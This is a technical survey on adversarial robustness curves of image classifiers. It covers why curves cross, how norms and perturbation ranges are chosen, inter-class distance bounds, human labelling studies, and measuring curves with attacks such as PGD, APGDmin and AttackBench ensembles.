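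A larger training size can reduce accuracy at small sizes substantially while improving robustness only modestly. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), raising the training size to 10/255 partway through training lowered the ordinary accuracy of two methods by 3.2 to 4.5 points and raised their accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point. In *SORA* (2026), which compares fast forms of adversarial training, the accuracy of N-FGSM fell from 87.4% to 61.2% as the training size rose from 4/255 to 16/255. Another method, MultiGrad, kept 74.9% accuracy at 16/255 but had no robust accuracy, so a larger training size doesn't guarantee a higher curve at large sizes.

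One proposed explanation for this drawback is that training with larger perturbations makes some useful features too risky to use. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) measured how much networks use features that several classes share. Networks trained at 12/255 and 16/255 used them markedly less than one trained at 8/255, both early in training and at their best point. This fits the explanation, but it is a correlation within one kind of experiment.

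Training methods can also differ in how steeply their curves fall. Ding and colleagues compared one of their MMA networks with a TRADES network that had almost the same accuracy on unperturbed images. The TRADES network was more accurate at 8/255 (52.9% to 47.2%) but less accurate at 20/255 (8.3% to 10.2%). *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a method that uses maps of the important parts of each image. Networks trained this way did well at 1/255 and 2/255, but their advantage over other adversarially trained networks shrank at 4/255 and 8/255. Networks trained with computer-generated maps were more accurate on unperturbed images but less robust than those trained with human-made maps, so their curves cross.

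### A kink near the training size

The training size can also be visible in a single curve. Risse and colleagues plotted ℓ∞ curves for networks trained with MMR + AT on several datasets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the slope changes at about 0.1, the training size for both. They did not report such a change for the CIFAR-10 network, trained at 2/255, or for one trained on German traffic signs at 4/255.

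They suggest the kink could be a sign of overfitting to the training size. Training might move the boundary until many inputs lie just over 0.1 away from it, which gives a good score at 0.1 but little protection at 0.11. Such a curve can easily cross the curve of a network that loses more inputs before 0.1 but fewer just after it.

We would also expect a kink at the perturbation size used in training if training worked as designed, because the adversarial loss does little to encourage robustness beyond that size. Whether that counts as overfitting depends on whether 0.1 was a meaningful limit. The plot shows one network per dataset, each trained at one size, so the match could also be an accident of the data. A stronger test would be to train the same network at several sizes and see whether the kink moves with them.

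### When the best classifier depends on the perturbation size

Better training cannot remove every crossing, because the best possible classifier at one perturbation size may differ from the best at another. If each is strictly better than the other at its own size, their curves must cross. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out the best classifiers for a simple case. Two classes have normal distributions with the same spherical spread, centred at μ and −μ, and a share π of all inputs belongs to the positive class. Along the line through the two centres, with distances in standard deviations, the classifier with the highest robust accuracy against an ℓ2 attacker has its threshold at

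$$c(\varepsilon) = \frac{\ln\big((1-\pi)/\pi\big)}{2(\|\mu\|_2 - \varepsilon)}$$

for ε below ‖μ‖₂. If the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and the threshold stays in the middle whatever ε is. One classifier then has the highest possible curve at every size below ‖μ‖₂, and no other curve can rise above it there. If one class is rarer, the threshold moves towards the rare class and beyond as ε grows. An attacker can turn a strip on either side of the threshold into errors, and on the common class's side the inputs quickly become dense. Moving the threshold away from them saves more inputs than it costs.

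Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. The formula puts the best threshold for unperturbed inputs at 0.69 and the best threshold for ε = 0.5 at 1.39. Calculating the robust accuracy of both classifiers gives:

| Size ε | Threshold at 0.69 | Threshold at 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| 0.5 | 79.2% | 81.4% |

The curves cross at a perturbation size of about ε = 0.31. The second classifier gains its robustness by neglecting the rare class. It recognises only 35% of unperturbed rare inputs, compared with 62% for the first. A classifier that always answered with the common class would score 80% at every perturbation size, and would beat the first classifier at ε = 0.5.

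With three classes, the best classifier can change abruptly as the perturbation size ε grows. Dobriban and colleagues consider three normal distributions in a row, where the outer classes each make up 35% of inputs and the middle one 30%. For unperturbed inputs, the best classifier assigns an interval to the middle class. But if that interval is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can push every input out of it, so the classifier gets no middle-class inputs right under attack, and the interval only adds errors on the outer classes. Above some ε, it is better never to predict the middle class. If the centres are one standard deviation apart, the classifier with an interval is more accurate on unperturbed inputs, by 60.2% to 58.9%. The classifier without one becomes more accurate under attack once ε exceeds only about 0.045, and it leads by 52.0% to 43.4% at ε = 0.35.

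Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the best classifier can change with ε even when two classes are equally common. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best linear classifier subtracts ε from the size of each feature's mean and drops any feature whose mean is smaller than ε. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a hundred others have means of 0.2. For unperturbed inputs, the best linear classifier uses all of them and gets 99% right. At ε = 0.2 and above, the best one uses only the strong feature. It gets 84% right without an attack and 79% at ε = 0.2, where the classifier that uses every feature gets 64%. The conflict between strong and weak features appears again here, as a property of the best linear classifiers. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) extends the two-class result to features that have different variances or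 are correlated. There, both the direction and the position of the best boundary can depend on ε.

These results hold for any amount of data and computing power, but only for data of these particular shapes. They don't explain the crossings on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common and no one knows the best possible classifier. They are more relevant to problems such as fraud or malware detection, where one class is often rare.

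### Any order at any finite set of sizes

Without assumptions about the data, the order of two classifiers at a few sizes implies almost nothing about their order at other sizes. Risse and colleagues published a proof that any order is possible at any finite set of positive sizes, but it contains slips. For example, one point's position depends on a size beyond the end of their list. The proof below keeps their two thresholds but places the points differently.

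In this example, all inputs lie on a line. Classifier Left has its threshold at −L and classifier Right at L. Each outputs class 1 above its threshold and class 0 below it. Half of the inputs belong to class 0 and lie left of −L, and the other half belong to class 1 and lie right of L, so both classifiers label every unperturbed input correctly.

Every class 1 input is more than 2L from Left's threshold at −L, so perturbations smaller than 2L can make Left misclassify only class 0 inputs. Left can misclassify a class 0 input once the perturbation size reaches that input's distance from −L. Similarly, perturbations smaller than 2L can make Right misclassify only class 1 inputs. Below 2L, each curve therefore depends on a different class, so the two curves can be designed separately.

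Let the sizes be s₁ < s₂ < … < sₖ, and let 2L be larger than sₖ. At size sᵢ, let the classifier that should trail have lost a share i/(2k) of all inputs and the one that should lead a share (i − 1)/(2k). Neither share has to fall between sizes, because each classifier had lost at most (i − 1)/(2k) at the previous size. To produce each increase, we place enough inputs at a distance between sᵢ₋₁ and sᵢ from the threshold, taking s₀ as zero. No classifier loses more than half of all inputs, which is the size of one class, and we place any remaining inputs further out than sₖ. The leader at each size is then ahead by exactly 1/(2k), which completes the proof.

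For example, let the sizes be 1, 2, 3 and 4, and let the lead alternate. With L = 3, put a quarter of all inputs at −4.5 and a quarter at −6.5, all in class 0. In class 1, put an eighth at 3.5, a quarter at 5.5 and an eighth at 8. The robust accuracies are:

| Size ε | Left | Right | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.875 | Left |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.875 | Right |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.625 | Left |
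| 4 | 0.500 | 0.625 | Right |

Real classifiers rarely change places as regularly as those in the construction, but the construction shows that testing at more sizes can never by itself rule out a crossing between the tested sizes. A large enough gap in accuracy can rule one out, because robustness curves never rise. If one classifier's accuracy at the upper end of an interval is at least as high as the other's at the lower end, it can't fall behind anywhere in between. In Hou and Liu's table, the network trained at 8/255 has 75.8% accuracy at 2/255, and the ordinarily trained network has 57.9% at 1/255. If those values are accurate, the adversarially trained network is ahead at every size from 1/255 to 2/255.

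### How the norm creates and removes crossings

Changing the norm stretches or compresses a linear classifier's robustness curve by a factor that depends on the classifier's weights. The curves of two linear classifiers can therefore cross in one norm but not in another. Risse and colleagues plot the curves of two such classifiers, and an example with four points is enough to check the effect by hand.

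Take the points (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.8), which belong to the positive class, and their negatives (−1, −0.2) and (−1, −0.8), which belong to the negative class. One classifier uses the sign of x₁ and the other the sign of x₁ + x₂. Both label all four points correctly. For sign(x₁), every point has a score of 1 or −1 and a distance of 1 in every norm. For sign(x₁ + x₂), the scores have sizes 1.2 and 1.8. To get the distances, divide by 2 in ℓ∞, by √2 in ℓ2 and by 1 in ℓ1:

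| Norm | Distances for sign(x₁) | Distances for sign(x₁ + x₂) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.9 | sign(x₁) dominates |
| ℓ2 | 1, 1 | 0.85, 1.27 | the curves cross at 1 |
| ℓ1 | 1, 1 | 1.2, 1.8 | sign(x₁ + x₂) dominates |

Every row uses the same data and classifiers, but each norm gives a different result. A classifier that spreads its weight over many features does comparatively badly in ℓ∞, where the attacker can change all of those features by the full amount at once. In ℓ1, the attacker has to divide a fixed total among the features.

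The averaging and single-feature classifiers of Tsipras and colleagues behave in the same way. With m = 100, η = 0.2 and p = 0.9, their robustness curves cross at ε = 0.072 in ℓ∞. An ℓ2 attacker with budget ε can shift the average of the hundred weak features by only ε/10, so the averaging classifier's robust accuracy becomes Φ(2 − ε). The single-feature classifier then has higher robust accuracy only between about ε = 0.72 and ε = 1. At ε = 1 its accuracy drops to zero, while the averaging classifier's is still 84%. An ℓ1 attacker can shift the average by only ε/100, so the averaging classifier still has 97% accuracy at ε = 1, and the single-feature classifier never has higher robust accuracy.

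## Fixing the threat model and the range of perturbation sizes

When two robustness curves cross, Risse and colleagues warn, an evaluator who is free to choose a single perturbation size can make either classifier look much better than the other. Choosing a range doesn't solve this, because the result can also depend on the range. Judging by the tested sizes, of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Ding and colleagues trained at 8/255 and 16/255, the first dominates from 0 to 8/255, neither dominates from 0 to 16/255, and the second dominates from 12/255 to 16/255. An evaluator who has already seen the curves can easily think of reasons for the range that favours their own method, even without meaning to cheat. Evaluators can guard against this by writing down the range, and their reasons for it, before measuring anything.

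The evaluator has to choose a distance metric, decide whether perturbations are worst-case or random, and set the smallest and largest perturbation sizes. These choices depend on the purpose of the test. Carlini and colleagues give three common purposes: defending against an actual attacker, finding out how a system behaves in the worst case, and measuring how far machine learning is from human abilities. For example, the owner of a spam filter needs to know what spammers can do, while someone comparing classifiers with people needs to know which changes leave people's answers the same.

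### Choosing the distance

The first choice is the distance, because two curves can cross in one norm and not in another. Ideally, it gives small values to changes that are easy for the attacker or harmless to the content, and large values to the rest. Carlini and colleagues suggest ℓ0 for inputs made of binary features, where the natural measure is the number of features the attacker changes.

No simple distance works well for photographs. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but usually counts as a large perturbation in every ℓp norm. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show the opposite problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with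 a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 size 19. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size, added to the original photograph, is imperceptible. A classifier should react to the pineapple and ignore the noise, so no single ℓ2 limit is right for both.

Tramèr and colleagues also show that constructing a perfect distance is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. Such a distance would place every input closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one, so anyone could classify a new input perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. An evaluator therefore has to use an imperfect distance and consider its errors when setting the range of perturbation sizes.

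A norm can also leave the attacker only partly specified. An ℓ1 budget, for example, limits the total change to an image but not how the attacker spreads it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single number in the image. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, the attack kept at least 95% of its success under some cap of 32/255 or less. At the tightest caps that preserved this much success, the largest change to any number was typically 80% smaller than without a cap. For these models, it hardly matters whether the real attacker can make drastic changes to single pixels. Adversarially trained models varied more in their sensitivity to the cap, so adding one could shift their curves by different amounts and move the point where they cross.

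### Worst-case or random perturbations

A robustness curve shows how a classifier performs against an attacker who finds the worst perturbation of each size. If the concern is sensor noise rather than an attacker, accuracy under random perturbations is more relevant, and the ranking of classifiers can be different.

The averaging and single-feature classifiers for Tsipras and colleagues' distribution show how much the threat model can matter. With a hundred weak features, their robustness curves cross at an ℓ∞ size of 0.072, and at 0.4 the averaging classifier has almost no robust accuracy left. If each feature instead receives independent random noise, drawn uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4, the noise largely cancels out across the hundred features, and the averaging classifier still gets 97.4% right. Even with noise between −1 and 1, it gets 95.8% right, against 90% for the single-feature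 classifier. The curves no longer cross at 0.072, and the averaging classifier is the better choice for someone who only has to withstand noise, although it does worse under attacks larger than 0.072.

Worst-case tests can be useful even when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a worst-case search may find one. If the search finds none, that is strong evidence that random disturbances won't cause errors either.

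The standard non-adversarial tests use common corruptions, such as blur, noise or fog, and grade them by severity. Severity replaces perturbation size on the horizontal axis, and two classifiers' curves can cross there as well. Unlike a robustness curve, a corruption curve can in principle rise, because each point tests only one severity, whereas an adversary allowed larger perturbations can still choose smaller ones.

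### The smallest size that matters

Most comparisons start at a perturbation size of zero, but *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) measures robustness over a stated interval of sizes whose lower end can be above zero.

Starting at zero makes sense if the classifier will mostly see ordinary inputs. For Ding and colleagues' two networks, a range that started at 8/255 would hide the large difference on unperturbed images. A higher starting point makes sense if the evaluator reports ordinary accuracy separately, or if every input that matters comes from an attacker. If the evaluator knew the attacker's budget, only one size would matter. A range then expresses the evaluator's uncertainty about the budget, and its lower end is the smallest budget that an attacker might plausibly have. (How much weight each size in the range deserves is a separate decision.)

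Image files usually store each colour value in steps of 1/255, so an attacker who has to submit a file can't make a nonzero ℓ∞ change smaller than 1/255. If two curves cross below that size, only their values at 0 and 1/255 matter in practice.

### The largest size and the distance between classes

Since robust accuracy assumes that the true label stays the same, the range should end before perturbations become large enough to change it.

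One way to look for this limit is to measure the distance between inputs with different labels, which Risse and colleagues call the inter-class distance. The smallest ℓ∞ distance they found was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. They conclude that every classifier must trade accuracy against robustness once the perturbation size reaches this distance.

If two inputs x and x′ have different labels and lie a distance D apart, no classifier can be robust on both once the attacker's budget ε reaches D/2. Their midpoint, (x + x′)/2, is D/2 away from each of them. The classifier has to give the midpoint a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two inputs. An attacker with a budget of D/2 can move that input to the midpoint and cause an error.

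Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both fully accurate and robust to perturbations of size r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class, which remains the input's own class after any perturbation smaller than half the distance between classes.

Yang and colleagues also measured inter-class distances, using whole training sets. Risse and colleagues used samples of 10,000 images for the three datasets above. These are the smallest ℓ∞ distances in each study and the corresponding bounds:

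| Dataset | Risse and colleagues | Half | Yang and colleagues | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | – | – |
| SVHN (house numbers) | – | – | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | – | – | 0.180 | 0.090 |

For traffic signs, the bound is about 9/255. For CIFAR-10, it is about 34/255 using the distance from Risse and colleagues and 27/255 using the distance from Yang and colleagues. The second is lower because it comes from a larger set of images, and adding images can lower the minimum distance but never raise it. The bound also depends on cleaning the data. SVHN contains the same image twice with different labels, which would make the distance zero, and Yang and colleagues removed it along with one very noisy image. Risse and colleagues also removed duplicates and corrupted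 images.

Perturbations slightly larger than the bound may barely lower the best possible robust accuracy. If only one pair in a set of 10,000 images lies close enough together to be affected, that accuracy falls from 100% to 99.99%. Real classifiers lose accuracy for other reasons at much smaller perturbation sizes. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that even the best defences have higher robust errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than the lowest possible errors estimated from the separation between classes. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found variants of MNIST with the same inter-class distance but different robust accuracies.

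### Perturbations that change the true label

The bigger problem with the half-distance bound is that it is based only on images in the dataset. Someone could draw a recognizable "5" that lies much closer to a given "3" than any "5" in MNIST does. A perturbation well below half the measured distance can therefore change the true label.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 random test images, a program looked for the closest training image of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and moved the test image towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% agreed on a label that differed from the original. The success rates were:

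| ℓ∞ size | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The evaluators were reliable on the unmodified digits, all agreeing on 98 of 100 images. An automated ℓ0 attack changed the label of 55% of images, altering about 26 pixels on average when it succeeded.

These results apply to perturbation sizes that researchers use. Risse and colleagues list 0.1 and 0.3 as the usual ℓ∞ sizes for MNIST, and 0.3 is below the half-distance bound in both studies. Yet at 0.3, a person with an image editor could change the true label of about a quarter of the images. The standard definition of robust accuracy would count those images as errors for a classifier that agreed with people on every image. Its robust accuracy on the hand-altered images would be at most 74% at 0.3 and 12% at 0.4.

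A high robustness curve can be a bad sign at perturbation sizes large enough to change an image's correct label. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at a perturbation size of 0.4. On images altered automatically, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's new labels only 63% of the time. On images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The certificate is valid, but it guarantees the original label even when the alteration has made that label wrong.

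The ranking of classifiers can also reverse. On the images whose label had changed at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and one adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at increasing ℓ∞ sizes and found that agreement with people fell as the training size rose. If the range extends past the point where labels change, the classifier that scores best there may be the one whose predictions stay the same when they should change.

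Natural images have the same problem, though the evidence, which Tramèr and colleagues collect from other researchers, is less systematic. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 can make a photograph of a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, and 32/255 was enough to turn one class gradually into another. Both 16/255 and 25/255 are below even the lower half-distance bound for CIFAR-10.

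### Human accuracy at 8/255

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether perturbations of size 8/255, the reference size for CIFAR-10, can change an image's correct label. Their best network classified 73.71% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three people and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong, and rated their confidence as high or low.

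If people were right about all the other attacked images, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, which implies that they got about 64% of the difficult images right. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 images, about 7% of the test set, as invalid. Fewer than two of the four labellers had given each of these images its original label, and nobody had done so confidently. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers saw the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

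The estimate of human accuracy could be off in either direction. All three people tested belonged to the research team. They were about 25 points more accurate on the unattacked versions, so they would have missed roughly a tenth of these small, blurry images anyway, which makes the attack look more damaging to people than it was. But the attack was designed to mislead the network, and one designed to mislead people might have lowered their accuracy further. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from networks of increasing size and training data and found that robust accuracy should level off near 90%. That is suggestively close to the human figure, but both numbers are rough.

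They propose removing 727 invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction is unfair when comparing two classifiers, because their network got every removed image wrong and so can only benefit. A rival that classified some of those images correctly would lose those successes. A fair version would have to judge the attacked images of both classifiers and remove an image for both or for neither.

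The choice of network also affects how often an attack changes the label people give an image. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. An evaluator checking a proposed upper end for the perturbation range should therefore show people images attacked using the most robust classifier in the comparison. With a weak classifier, the perturbations will look like meaningless noise and the limit will seem safe.

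Some researchers have set the upper end by eye. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses two limits for CIFAR-10: 16/255, because larger perturbations become visible, and 30/255, because beyond that people no longer recognise the class. The second limit looks too high, given that 25/255 can be enough to fool people. For CIFAR-10, a range that ends at 8/255 includes some invalid images, and one that ends at 16/255 needs to be checked by human labellers.

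### Where the conventional sizes come from

Most evaluators use a conventional size for the upper end of the range, such as 8/255, instead of deriving one. Risse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody has given reasons for the usual choices. The denominator comes from the 8-bit format of image files. The numerator seems to persist because researchers need to compare their results with earlier ones. *SORA*, for example, adopts 8/255 for most of its datasets because previous work did.

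A conventional ℓ2 size for one dataset can become the basis for sizes on others. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) calls 0.5 the relatively standard size for CIFAR-10 and gets most of its other sizes by scaling 0.5 roughly with the square root of the number of values in an image. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the scaled size is 7 × 0.5 = 3.5. The paper uses 3.5 for a restricted version of ImageNet and 3 for the full one, which is also today's ℓ2 reference size for ImageNet. Scaling by the square root keeps the typical change per value constant, but it doesn't account for what the images show or how close the classes are.

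ℓ∞ sizes are not well matched to the data either. Yang and colleagues give 0.031, or about 8/255, as the typical size for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although the half-distance bound is more than twice as large for CIFAR-10. On German traffic signs, 8/255 would lie just below the bound of about 9/255.

Recent work on medical images treats the convention more carefully. *SORA* lowers the perturbation size to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, to avoid changing their true labels. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* uses 4/255 and repeats its main comparison at 8/255, where the trends stay the same. There is good reason to include the conventional size when comparing classifiers on a familiar dataset, because readers can then compare the results with published ones, but it shouldn't determine where the range ends.

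### What real attackers can change

Gilmer and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that what they call the standard rules don't describe real attackers. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random input and may change it by up to ε in some ℓp norm. They count well over fifty papers that follow these rules, many of which cite security as their motivation. Some real attackers only have to preserve an input's content, some only have to avoid looking suspicious, and some can submit anything they like. Many don't start from a given input.

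The standard rules most closely describe an attacker whose changes to an image must go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where this was a strict requirement and found no compelling example. They concede that subtle changes can help an attacker deny the attack or continue it for longer. But an attacker who fails with invisible changes can try visible ones. For instance, people who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past automatic copyright filters, and viewers tolerate this. The limit on such changes is the point where the match is no longer worth watching, which ℓp norms measure badly. A range that ends where perturbations become visible is easier to justify for measuring worst-case behaviour or comparing machines with people than for security.

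Attacks on physical objects involve larger changes to a smaller area. Researchers have put stickers on stop signs to make image classifiers misread them, and Gilmer and colleagues note that these stickers are far from subtle. The attack fits the standard rules only if perturbation size is measured by the number of changed pixels (ℓ0). A more natural measure would be the share of the sign that the stickers cover, and the range could end where human drivers stop recognising the sign. But an attacker doesn't have to stay within that range, since covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over takes less skill and always works. The makers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, so a classifier's advantage against large stickers may add little safety.

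An attacker who modifies malware or spam has to preserve its function but not its appearance. A malicious program has to keep working, and a spam email has to deliver its advertisement. Carlini and colleagues point out that changes to malware don't need to be small. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that attackers would limit themselves to changing a few of the features a malware detector uses, since they can encrypt the harmful part of a program and vary the code that unpacks it.

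Size can still matter in these cases because larger changes may cost the attacker more. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an imperfect malware detector may be useful if it relies on features that are expensive to alter. They also regard an ℓ0 limit as realistic in some earlier work on spam, where each changed word may make the advertisement less effective. If some changes cost more than others, the evaluator can give feature i a price cᵢ and measure a perturbation by its total cost, Σ cᵢ|δᵢ|, a weighted version of ℓ1. The robustness curve then shows how many malicious inputs the classifier still catches when the attacker can spend a given amount on each, and the range ends where the attack would cost more than it earns.

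## Measuring the curve with attacks

After choosing a distance and a range of perturbation sizes, the evaluator has to estimate each classifier's curve over that range. For neural networks, this usually means running attacks. A successful attack puts an upper limit on the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on that input, but a failed attack doesn't show that no such perturbation exists. The measured curve may therefore lie well above the true one, but never below it. This error matters more when it differs between the classifiers, as it often does, because the measured curves can then cross where the true ones don't, or miss a crossing that exists.

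### Three ways to get a curve

PGD is a fixed-budget attack. It starts from a random perturbation within the limit ε and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. Whenever a step goes beyond the limit, the attack moves the perturbation back inside. Each step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the output and a backward pass to compute the gradient. If each pass counts as one query, a 100-step attack uses 200 queries per input.

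The simplest way to get a curve from such an attack is to repeat it over a grid of sizes:

1. Attack every correctly classified input at the smallest size.
2. Record the share of all inputs that the classifier still gets right.
3. Move to the next size and attack only the survivors.

The result is one point on the curve for each size, and the grid can miss crossings between them.

For their fixed-budget attacks, Dong and colleagues instead used a binary search, which estimates each input's distance separately:

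1. Find a size at which the attack succeeds and make it the upper limit. The lower limit is zero.
2. Attack at the size halfway between the limits.
3. After a success, lower the upper limit to that size. After a failure, raise the lower limit to it.
4. Repeat until the limits are close together, and take the upper limit as the distance.

Starting from 32/255, seven halvings bring the limits to within 0.25/255 of each other. A grid that fine would need 128 sizes. However, the search never returns to sizes below one at which the attack failed. If the attack fails early by bad luck, the reported distance is still a valid upper bound, but it may be far too high. The search also needs a different ε for each input, and Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that some attack implementations don't support this.

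A minimum-norm attack adjusts the perturbation size as it searches and returns the smallest successful perturbation it has found. The evaluator runs it once per input and sorts the resulting sizes, which gives the measured robust accuracy at every ε.

These are typical costs for the three procedures. The 500 steps are the setting that Scionis and colleagues used:

| Procedure | Runs per input | Queries per input | Result |
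|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-size grid, 100 steps per run | up to 10 | up to 2,000 | ten points |
| Binary search from 32/255, 100 steps per run | 8 | 1,600 | distance to the nearest 0.25/255 |
| Minimum-norm attack, 500 steps | 1 | 1,000 | distance |

### How a minimum-norm attack finds a small perturbation

One recent minimum-norm attack is APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues built from APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The rule for changing the size limit, or radius, comes from an earlier attack called Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN). For each input, APGDmin works as follows:

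1. Estimate the distance to the decision boundary by treating the classifier as linear near the input, and use this as the first radius. In ℓ∞, the estimate is the gap between the class scores divided by the sum of the absolute values of its gradient, just like the exact distance for a linear classifier.
2. Take a gradient step and move the perturbation back inside the radius if necessary.
3. If the perturbation causes an error, save it if it is the smallest so far, and shrink the radius. If it doesn't, enlarge the radius.
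4. Repeat, changing the radius by less and less. At certain checkpoints, halve the step size and restart from the best perturbation found.

Suppose an input's true distance to the decision boundary is 5/255 and the first radius is 4/255. The attack can't succeed there, so the radius grows until a perturbation of size 5.4/255 causes an error. The attack saves that perturbation, tries a smaller radius, fails at 4.9/255 and enlarges the radius again. As the changes in radius get smaller, the smallest successful perturbation should approach 5/255 in size. It can still end up well above that if the gradient leads the attack to a distant part of the boundary while a nearer part lies in another direction.

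### Combining several attacks

Different attacks fail on different inputs. Suppose one attack finds distances of 4/255 and 9/255 for two inputs, and another finds 7/255 and 5/255. At 6/255, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 0.5. But the smaller distances for the two inputs are 4/255 and 5/255, so the robust accuracy at 6/255 is zero. Taking the smallest distance for each input can lower the measured curve but never raise it, and the result is still an upper bound on the true curve because each distance comes from a perturbation that fools the classifier.

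Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this combined result, although they note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to it. Reporting the combined result also avoids claims that A is more robust than B against one attack and less robust against another. Such a reversal is evidence only about the attacks, even though it may look like a crossing.

Running the same attack more than once can also give several distances per input. Carlini and colleagues report that starting from random points can reduce the perturbation needed by 10%, and that at least ten starting points work well. Targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than trying to cause any error, even though any error counts as a success.

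### The attack frontier and the Attack Optimality Index

If an evaluator runs a whole pool of attacks on a classifier and keeps the smallest distance for each input, the resulting curve is what Scionis and colleagues call the attack frontier. It is the lowest curve that the pool can produce. AttackBench, the framework that Cinà and colleagues describe, scores each attack by how close its own curve comes to the frontier. The score for attack *a* on one classifier is the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

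$$\text{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_*}$$

Here ε_min is the smallest size at which the frontier reaches zero. A_a is the area under the attack's curve up to that size, and A_* is the area under the frontier. An attack that never succeeded would leave the curve flat at ρ(0), and the region under it would be a rectangle of area ρ(0)ε_min. The AOI is therefore the area the attack removes from this rectangle divided by the area the whole pool removes.

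Suppose the frontier gives the true distances for classifier A from the ten-input example. In units of 1/255, ε_min is 9, the rectangle's area is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the area under the frontier is 4.4. If an attack overestimates every nonzero distance by 1/255, the area under its curve is 5.2. The attack's AOI is then (8.1 − 5.2)/(8.1 − 4.4), or about 0.78.

An attack with an AOI of 1 matches the best results in the pool, but it may not find the true distances. If every attack in the pool misses the same perturbations, the frontier and all the scores are too high.

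In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues score 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They give every attack the same number of queries and keep the best perturbation it finds, whereas many libraries return only the last. They then average each attack's AOI over the networks. The top attacks were σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD, but scores also depended on the library used. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. Two groups that both report using APGD could therefore publish curves that aren't comparable.

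### Ensembles with a fixed number of queries

Running a whole pool of attacks on every new classifier would be expensive, so Scionis and colleagues looked for smaller combinations that come close to the frontier. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, with random restarts where an attack allows them and extra runs aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes. They ran the pool on 17 of their 30 models and recorded the best distance after every ten queries. From these records, they built an ensemble for each norm with a greedy procedure:

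1. Start with no attacks.
2. For each attack, calculate how much the average AOI would rise if it had more queries, and divide by the number of queries added.
3. Make the addition with the best ratio.
4. Repeat until the total runs out or no addition helps.

The ensembles come in three sizes, with totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per input. The larger ensembles extend the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start at 4,000 queries and continue the same run later. In ℓ∞, the 4,000-query ensemble uses 3,200 queries for APGDmin, with two loss functions, and 800 for FMN. Some attacks run for only 100 or 200 queries because longer runs rarely improved the result.

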